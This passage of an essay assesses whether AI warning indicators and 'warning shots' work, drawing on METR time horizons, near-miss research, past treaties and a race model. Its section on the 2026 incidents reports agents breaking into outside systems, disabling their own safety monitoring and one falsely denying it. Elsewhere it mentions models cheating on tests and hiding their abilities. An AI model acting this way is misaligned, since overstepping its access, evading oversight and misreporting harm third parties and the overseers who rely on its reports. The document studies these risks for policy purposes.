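Time horizons also leave out much of what makes work difficult, because the tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to what a new employee who doesn't know the project could do in two hours. Models do less well when success is a matter of judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How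 good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real work at the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the commentator Ramez Naam compared estimates in the style of METR's with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because the tasks and methods differ, but they are still a good reason not to assume that an AI with a 27-hour horizon can do any 27-hour job.

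A more basic limitation is that nobody can test time horizons as a warning of catastrophe. Calculating the loss function requires the share of past catastrophes that the indicator missed, and no such catastrophe has happened. The false-alarm rate is also hard to measure. Economists can count how often the credit gap crosses a threshold without a crisis following, because the gap rises and falls. The record time horizon only rises, so it will cross 100 hours once, and a single crossing without a catastrophe would show very little.

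Time horizons are better suited to planning. If a company wants stronger security in place before models can do 270-hour tasks, and the work will take a year, then on the current trend it should start when models can do 27-hour tasks. If progress is slower than that, the company will finish early.

### Forecasting when a capability will appear

A better indicator would show that a particular dangerous ability was about to appear. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, did this for a harmless ability in very small language models. The ability is to predict that a repeated sequence will continue as it did before. It depends on a part of the model called an *induction head*, which forms quite suddenly during training. As a precursor, Howe used a simpler part that forms earlier and keeps track of which item came just before the current one.

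Howe trained 30 models that were identical except for their random starting values. The precursor appeared about 975 training steps before the ability, or about 15% of the training up to that point, and models that formed it early nearly always gained the ability early. A rule based on each model's overall error ranked the models just as well, but it detected the change as it was happening and gave only 50 steps' notice, which would have left almost no time to act.

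Howe also trained models that could never gain the ability, because their data contained no repetition or their design was too simple. Any alarm in these models was false, and at first there were none. Howe then invented a language in which the precursor was useful for another purpose, and the alarm went off in all ten models that could not gain the ability. Requiring a second sign, an early improvement in copying, removed the false alarms.

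The right version of the alarm produced no false alarms in 33 such models. By the rule of three, that result is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of about 9%.

Howe set the rule in advance and applied it to two new groups of ten models. It gave the right range of dates for all ten models in the first group and nine in the second. But halving the speed at which the models learned more than doubled the delay between the precursor and the ability, so the rule's fixed delay no longer held. Howe replaced it with a proportion, in which the ability appears after about 1.19 times as much training time as the precursor. This worked for all five models in a further test.

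Howe says the work has not established whether its findings apply to the most advanced AI systems. Most worrying abilities have no known precursor, and finding one would require understanding how the model produces them. Companies usually train one large model at a time, without versions that cannot gain the ability, so they cannot count false alarms. They also keep changing their training methods, which can disrupt the timing. Nobody knows why the proportion is 1.19 or whether it would be the same for other abilities. The study's most useful contribution may be its method, since any company could train small models with a particular ability blocked and check whether its indicator still gave false alarms.

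### When a measure becomes a target

An indicator that worked in the past may stop working once people act on it. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down when authorities use it for control, a principle now called *Goodhart's law*. If regulators restrict bank lending, borrowers can turn to other lenders, and a measure of bank loans will stay low while total debt grows. Beltran and colleagues therefore count credit from all lenders.

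An indicator can also look unreliable if supervisors respond to its alarm and prevent a crisis, because the record will show an alarm with no crisis after it. Alessi and Detken point out that central bankers may face criticism in such cases, because nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. Researchers who test an indicator therefore need to record what officials did after each alarm, as well as whether a crisis came.

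AI developers compete on the abilities that public tests measure. The essay *How to game the METR plot* argues that METR measures the kind of task that developers are actively trying to improve, which helps produce the steady trend in its results. Models can also cheat on tests, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) found many cases of OpenAI's GPT-5 doing so. Both problems make models look more capable than they are, which leads to false alarms. If a company wanted to stay below a capability threshold, or a model hid its abilities, tests would make the model look less capable than it is, which would lead to misses.

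Keeping some tasks secret and replacing old ones reduces these problems, but each replacement makes the results harder to compare with earlier ones. Combining measures that are hard to distort at the same time also helps. For example, a developer can more easily train a model to do well on software tasks than change how many working days the model saves its customers.

### What to ask of an indicator

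People first need a reason to believe an indicator, such as a record of many past events. Even if an indicator gave warning of all three known catastrophes, its true detection rate could be as low as 37%, since at that rate it would have a 1-in-20 chance of detecting all three.

An indicator with no track record of predicting catastrophes can still be supported by a mechanism that people understand well enough to test piece by piece. Astronomers have never predicted the impact of a large asteroid, but they have tested the laws of motion in many other ways. In October 2008, they correctly predicted, less than a day ahead, that a small asteroid would hit the atmosphere over Sudan. For AI, someone would have to show how a longer time horizon leads to a particular harm and test each step separately.

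The warning also has to come early enough for people to debate the precaution and put it into effect. If officials take six months to decide on a larger buffer and banks then have a year to meet it, a warning 16 months before a crisis is two months too late.

Researchers must also have measured the indicator's false-alarm rate on cases that weren't used to choose the threshold. They can do this even for a catastrophe that has never happened, as long as the indicator moves up and down or they can create harmless cases, as Howe did. Without a false-alarm rate, nobody can work out how likely the catastrophe is after an alarm, and therefore which precautions the alarm justifies.

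Finally, a written statement should specify what action will follow when the indicator crosses the threshold, who will take it and when it will end. The action has to allow for the indicator's weaknesses. Time horizons would be a poor reason to shut down an AI company, but a company could promise to repeat all its dangerous-capability tests within two weeks whenever the record horizon doubles. A false alarm would then waste only the cost of the tests.

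## Judging whether to wait for a warning shot

People who distrust forecasts and indicators sometimes prefer to wait for a warning shot, an event striking enough to settle the argument. Waiting works only if a warning shot comes before the catastrophe, people interpret it correctly, and it leads to the right action in time. If each of these three conditions had a 70% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were, waiting would work about a third of the time. Even at 90% each, it would fail more than a quarter of the time.

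### Whether a warning will come first

The chance that a smaller event will precede a catastrophe depends on the type of catastrophe. Asteroids the size of the one that exploded over Chelyabinsk arrive far more often than large ones, and a banking crisis in one country can alert supervisors in others. But the first release of mirror bacteria could itself be catastrophic.

The case for expecting a warning from AI is that weaker systems will fail first. Companies release a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last. An early model that tried to escape its developer's control, or broke into other people's computers to finish a task, would probably do it clumsily, and someone would notice. Suppose ten generations of models come before the first one that could cause a catastrophe, and each has a 20% chance of failing visibly. If those chances are independent, the chance of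 at least one warning is about 89%.

*Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposite view. Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. They argue that an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy mistake that gives people time to shut it down. They also doubt that damage grows in proportion to ability, since an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. A capable AI might also wait to attack until it expected to succeed. In the example, if such caution cut each generation's chance of a visible failure from 20% to 1%, the chance of any warning would fall to about 10%.

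The disagreement is largely about whether AI will become able to cause a catastrophe before or after it becomes able to hide its intentions. Each side has some evidence. In several of the incidents of 2026 described below, models acted recklessly and made no attempt to hide it, which fits the view that clumsy failures come first. But models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, which they would need to do to hide their intentions. People can therefore reasonably expect a warning about reckless AI, but should be much less confident of one about AI that deceives them patiently.

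People may also draw the wrong lesson from early accidents. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies could respond that the real danger is AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies could say that a smarter model would have noticed. Either response might be sensible for that accident and still speed up the development of superintelligence. However, the accident would also show that companies cannot reliably control what their models do, and the larger danger shares that cause. Whether people drew that conclusion would depend on what they already believed.

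A warning can also come too late to be useful. A pandemic severe enough to frighten governments might take up all their attention while AI development continued. By then, hospitals and banks might also depend on the kind of system that had failed, so patching it would look safer than switching it off.

### Whether people will read it correctly

Experiments on near misses give reasons to doubt the second claim. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students, NASA employees and NASA contractors each read about a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure, and then rated the manager. They rated the manager about as well after a near miss as after a success, and clearly worse after a failure, although only luck separated the near miss from the failure.

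In a second set of studies, people who knew about earlier near misses chose the riskier option more often than those who did not. In one of these studies, participants ran the daily operations of a vehicle on a simulated space mission and had to consider the risk of damage to its wheels. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data on failures, but only one group read a paragraph about earlier near misses.

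Participants felt safer after a near miss, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that participants were not simply treating survival as evidence that the system was robust, which might have been reasonable. Giving people an accurate probability may therefore not be enough to correct the mistake.

Bayes' rule shows how much a manager can underestimate risk by counting a near miss as a success. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a spacecraft's design is unsafe. An unsafe design has a near miss on 20% of flights and a disaster on 2%, while a safe design has a near miss on 2% and a disaster on 0.2%. A near miss is therefore ten times as likely if the design is unsafe, and seeing one raises the probability that it is unsafe from 10% to about 53%. A manager who records only that the flight avoided disaster would instead lower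 that probability to 9.8%.

The effect also appears outside space missions. In a study by Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), people who read about near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance, even if they had a particular interest in risk. Tinsley and colleagues later found the same pattern among people with different amounts of real experience of hazards, except when they saw the event as a disaster that almost happened.

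If a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, residents can conclude that the city is safe from hurricanes or that it was lucky. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses. Dillon thinks the difference lies mainly in how bad people imagine the consequences would be, rather than in how likely they think another storm is. Officials who want residents to prepare should therefore describe what the storm would have done to the city as well as quoting its probability.

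Evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed. Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite field data from 1978 suggesting that people who escaped flood damage by luck later let their insurance lapse. But *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a study of agricultural students in Ireland, reviews research in which some farmers became more careful after a near miss and others became less careful. Dillon also describes a study of people in South Carolina who evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, which hit North Carolina instead. The unnecessary evacuation had only a minor influence on their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. People may react differently to a false alarm they acted on than to a danger they ignored without being harmed.

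Most of the experiments used hypothetical situations, and none involved a government facing a danger it had never seen. They are good evidence that people can interpret the same near miss differently, but weak evidence about how a cabinet would react to one. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for workplace health specialists, similarly says that until something bad happens, most people see near misses as false alarms, while safety professionals see them as warnings.

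People may also recognize a warning without understanding its cause. In January 1967, a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the fire to its probable source, a damaged wire near a leaking coolant pipe, and to see that the cabin's pure oxygen had made it worse. Six of the seven missions that later tried to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually cannot find the cause in this way. The developer instead retrains the model until the behaviour becomes rare, so the next model may fail for the same unknown reason.

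Gradual change makes warnings harder to notice. Around 2010, some people expected the world to take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models have since done both in laboratory tests, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe the reaction as a "collective shrug". Each case was only slightly worse than the last, and often happened in an artificial test. Research by Rachit Dubey and colleagues on climate data suggests a partial remedy. People perceived more change when they saw whether a lake had frozen each winter than when they saw a graph of rising temperatures. AI evaluators could report whether any model has yet taken over a well-protected network, instead of publishing only scores that rise a little every month.

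### How earlier disasters led to action

Governments also have to be ready to act on a warning they have understood. The American political scientist John Kingdon argued that policy changes suddenly when three things come together: a problem that people can no longer deny, a workable solution, and a favourable political mood. This opens a *policy window*, usually for a short time, in which people who have promoted a proposal for years can persuade a government to adopt it. A warning shot may make people accept that there is a problem, but someone has to have prepared a solution beforehand.

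The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, released very little radiation and caused no immediate deaths. About 140,000 people left the area anyway. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days earlier and may have added to the fear. American regulators improved operator training and emergency planning, and the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect its members' plants. Other countries studied the accident and changed some of their practices but did not negotiate a treaty. The accident had done no harm abroad, and the United States could use its own rules to fix the faults the accident revealed.

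The explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe. The Soviet Union did not disclose the accident until workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments had adopted two treaties, one on warning other countries about nuclear accidents and one on helping after them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could draft them quickly because it already had nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and the Soviet Union was already a member. Plant operators then created a worldwide association modelled on the American institute.

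Governments adopted those treaties impressively quickly, but the treaties covered the easiest part of the problem. Neither required any country to make its reactors safer, and governments did not adopt a treaty on reactor safety until 1994. Chernobyl also did great harm, and anyone who hopes for an AI equivalent is hoping for a disaster of that kind.

The ozone treaty took much longer to prepare. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. The chemical industry resisted regulation for about a decade. By the time scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, the UN Environment Programme had built a framework for negotiations. DuPont, a leading producer, soon supported international limits as it worked on substitutes. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and have since phased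 out about 98% of the chemicals it covers.

Pandemics have had less consistent effects. Countries worked together to contain SARS within about four months in 2003, and two years later they strengthened the International Health Regulations. COVID-19 did far more damage, but the treaty that followed, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, took more than three years to negotiate. It does not include the United States and has no direct means of enforcement, and negotiators left disputes over sharing samples of new pathogens to later talks.

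| Event | Serious harm across borders | Cause agreed at the time | International body ready | Main international response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No | Yes | Yes | Voluntary safety reviews |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two treaties within five months |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Not fully | Yes | Treaty in two years |
| SARS, 2003 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stronger rules in two years |
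| COVID-19, 2020 | Yes | Virus yes, origin no | Yes | Limited treaty after five years |

These cases suggest five conditions that help turn a disaster into an agreement: an existing institution, a clear cause, harm across borders, a ready solution, and governments with aligned interests. The conditions are plausible, but five cases are too few to establish them. Five yes-or-no conditions have 32 possible combinations, so many different rules would fit the same history. Whoever chooses the cases also knows how they ended, and can easily judge whether governments' interests were aligned by whether they signed a treaty.

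Some events don't fit the rules well. When diplomats finished the Montreal Protocol, scientists had not yet firmly established what was causing the ozone hole. The 2011 Fukushima accident had a clear cause and the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, and the IAEA was far more experienced by then, but the accident led only to a non-binding plan. Governments also agreed to treaties on Antarctica and outer space without a disaster to prompt them.

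Even so, the comparison gives some reason to worry about AI. The IAEA had both technical knowledge of nuclear power and the trust of rival governments, and no international body has both for AI. The cause of an AI disaster might also be hard to establish. If someone used a model to help design a virus, investigators might never find out, because the company might not have kept the conversations, or the person might have spread the work over several models. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, even though they don't have to work out whether an AI model was involved.

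A warning shot may also lead to the wrong action, because anyone with a plan can use the event to promote it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the attacks to pursue that aim, although Iraq had little connection with them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that any useful response to an AI disaster would also come from people who had prepared it beforehand.

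They offer COVID-19 as an example of a wasted warning. Many experts thought a laboratory accident might have caused the pandemic, and that possibility should have been reason enough to stop the riskiest research on viruses, yet no worldwide ban followed. This is a fair criticism of international policy, but it understates the response in the United States, which suspended funding for much of that research in 2025. The pandemic's influence on that decision is hard to judge, since the government had already paused such funding in 2014.

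### When a warning leaves the incentives unchanged

Companies or countries in a race might understand a warning perfectly and continue anyway. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) uses a model to show how this could happen between two rivals developing *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can do all the intellectual work people can.

The first to deploy AGI pays a cost *I*. With probability π (pi) the AGI is safe, and the winner gets a prize *V*. Otherwise both sides suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. If the loser gets none of the prize, the average payoffs are

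going first = π × *V* − (1 − π) × *D* − *I*

coming second = −(1 − π) × *D*

Subtracting the second from the first leaves π × *V* − *I*. The harm from the catastrophe cancels out because both sides suffer it no matter who deploys.

Suppose the prize is $100 billion, deployment costs $10 billion, and AGI has a 90% chance of being safe. Both sides at first think a catastrophe would cost each of them $1 trillion, but a warning shot persuades them that it would cost each of them $2 trillion.

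| Average payoff, in billions of dollars | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Going first | −20 | −120 |
| Coming second | −100 | −200 |
| Advantage of going first | 80 | 80 |

Going first loses money on average in both columns, but coming second loses more, so each side still has the same reason to hurry. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which rivals deploy despite an expected loss, and shows that this region grows as the catastrophe becomes more costly.

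A warning shot can even speed up the race if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose one side believes that its own AGI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%. Before the warning, that side sees a $180 billion advantage in going first, partly because doing so would stop the rival from deploying something more dangerous. After the warning, the advantage is $280 billion.

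These results depend heavily on what happens if one side waits. Tan assumes the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy if the other side waits. The model also has only two players, who are equally exposed to the catastrophe, and the winner takes almost everything. If waiting gave some chance that nobody would deploy, the size of the catastrophe would matter again.

In the example, suppose that each side gains and loses nothing if neither deploys. Before the warning, waiting is better than going first only if a side is more than 80% sure that its rival will wait too. After the warning, 40% is enough. The warning shot greatly reduces how much the rivals need to trust each other, though they still have an incentive to race. Tan contrasts the model with a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the research institute RAND, which examined rivals who could still choose whether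 to race. In that study, stable cooperation was possible when the harm from a catastrophe exceeded the advantage of moving first.

A warning might also persuade both sides that AGI is less likely to be safe, which would reduce the expected prize. But with these figures, going first would remain advantageous until the chance of success fell from 90% to 10%.

Tan concludes that a warning shot helps only if it leads governments to change the payoffs. They could require a company to put down a deposit before deployment, and keep it if the company deployed without an independent safety certificate. For full protection, the deposit would have to be twice what each side would lose in a catastrophe. Tan accepts that nobody could put down enough to cover global ruin, but argues that smaller deposits would still discourage some unsafe deployments. Governments could also make the winner share the prize.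 In the original example, the loser would need about 48% of it for the two sides to wait as long as is best for them jointly.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 AI companies disclosed several failures that could have acted as warning shots. The best known is the "Hugging Face incident", a break-in by OpenAI agents during a hacking test. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

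Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributed the incidents to the models' behavior as well as the setup. It found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. Meta confirmed a similar break-in, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and so did Google, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Because several companies had the same kind of accident, one careless team is a less likely explanation.

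In June an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), and most of them were from May or June.

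These events support the first of the three claims in part. Visible failures did come before any catastrophe, and they came from models that were reckless rather than cunning. But they can't show that a more dangerous failure would also come with a warning. The delays are also a problem, because a government can't act on a warning that only the company knows about.

People read near misses like these as reassuring, alarming or both. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied weakening it. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no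 satisfying explanation.

Companies responded first. OpenAI tightened its safety rules in August, soon after the Hugging Face incident. The changes dealt with the same kind of failure, so the incident very probably caused much of the tightening. It is less clear whether the incident also led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra in September. The stricter requirements may have contributed, but the model had also done badly in its own tests.

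In October Anthropic gave six staff members of the evaluator METR access much like that of its employees, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. The companies could have taken these steps in response to the incidents, but they could equally have been responding to pressure from employees and the public, or following earlier plans.

Governments' reactions are even harder to explain. On 14 September, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Three weeks later he announced a task force on superintelligence, and in early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on 19 November, Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reported that he had told foreign leaders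 the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

The timing alone is weak evidence that the incidents softened the tone in October, because there were other possible causes in the same few weeks. Public attention to AI risk had surged in September after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction (described in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*). An election was also approaching.

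The link is clearest in Australia, where the government began planning tighter rules after a breach of its own system. In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on 30 November for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. The proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover the disclosure of incidents, among other things (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). But the main reason Burnham gave was a forecast that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, rather than a reaction to a break-in.

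To judge whether a warning shot caused a measure or merely preceded it, we can check whether the measure was already in preparation, as the UN's asteroid proposals were before Chelyabinsk. We can also check whether it addresses what went wrong. A rule requiring companies to tell a government promptly when their agents enter its systems would directly address the Medicare breach, whereas a task force on superintelligence might have many origins.

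By Kingdon's account, the incidents made the problem harder to deny, but governments had not agreed on a solution. The American task force, the Australian plans and the British proposal did not yet require AI developers to do anything differently. But three months is a short time for governments. The ozone treaty took two years, even after a decade of preparation.

### Whether governments can act without a disaster

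Some people who worry about AI reject the idea that governments need a warning shot. They argue that the usual comparisons are misleading, because politicians could wait for most disasters to happen with little risk to themselves. A reactor accident, for example, was unlikely to kill the people who regulated reactors. On this view, if a single AI failure could kill everyone, politicians who understood this would take it as seriously as a possible war. Supporters also find it grim to hope for a deadly event because it would persuade others.

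Their best example is nuclear weapons. Governments understood how destructive an atomic bomb would be before anyone had exploded one, and after the Second World War both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted to abolish such weapons.

The history of nuclear weapons is good evidence that governments can take a calculation seriously without a disaster, but not that they will respond with restraint. The governments that recognized the danger early tried to build a bomb first, much as Tan's model would predict. Some scientists, including the physicist Niels Bohr, urged international control before anyone had used the bomb, but governments made formal proposals only after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Those proposals failed because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on the details.

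Another reply is that most people change their minds because of something they can see or feel, not because of an abstract argument, even one about their own survival. It does not have to be a real disaster. The comet that struck Jupiter in 1994 harmed no one but helped persuade Congress to search for asteroids, and *The China Syndrome* gave Americans a picture of a nuclear accident before they had one. A realistic exercise or a public demonstration of an AI attack on an isolated network might do the same for AI, though audiences may still dismiss a demonstration as artificial, as they have dismissed many laboratory tests.

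Governments and funders find it easiest to act when few people have much to lose. Countries agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit before any had put them there, and several research funders ruled out paying for mirror bacteria when hardly anyone wanted to make them. More than a billion people already use AI, and some of the world's largest companies back it. Each year of waiting for a clearer warning gives more people a reason to resist the measures that warning would justify.
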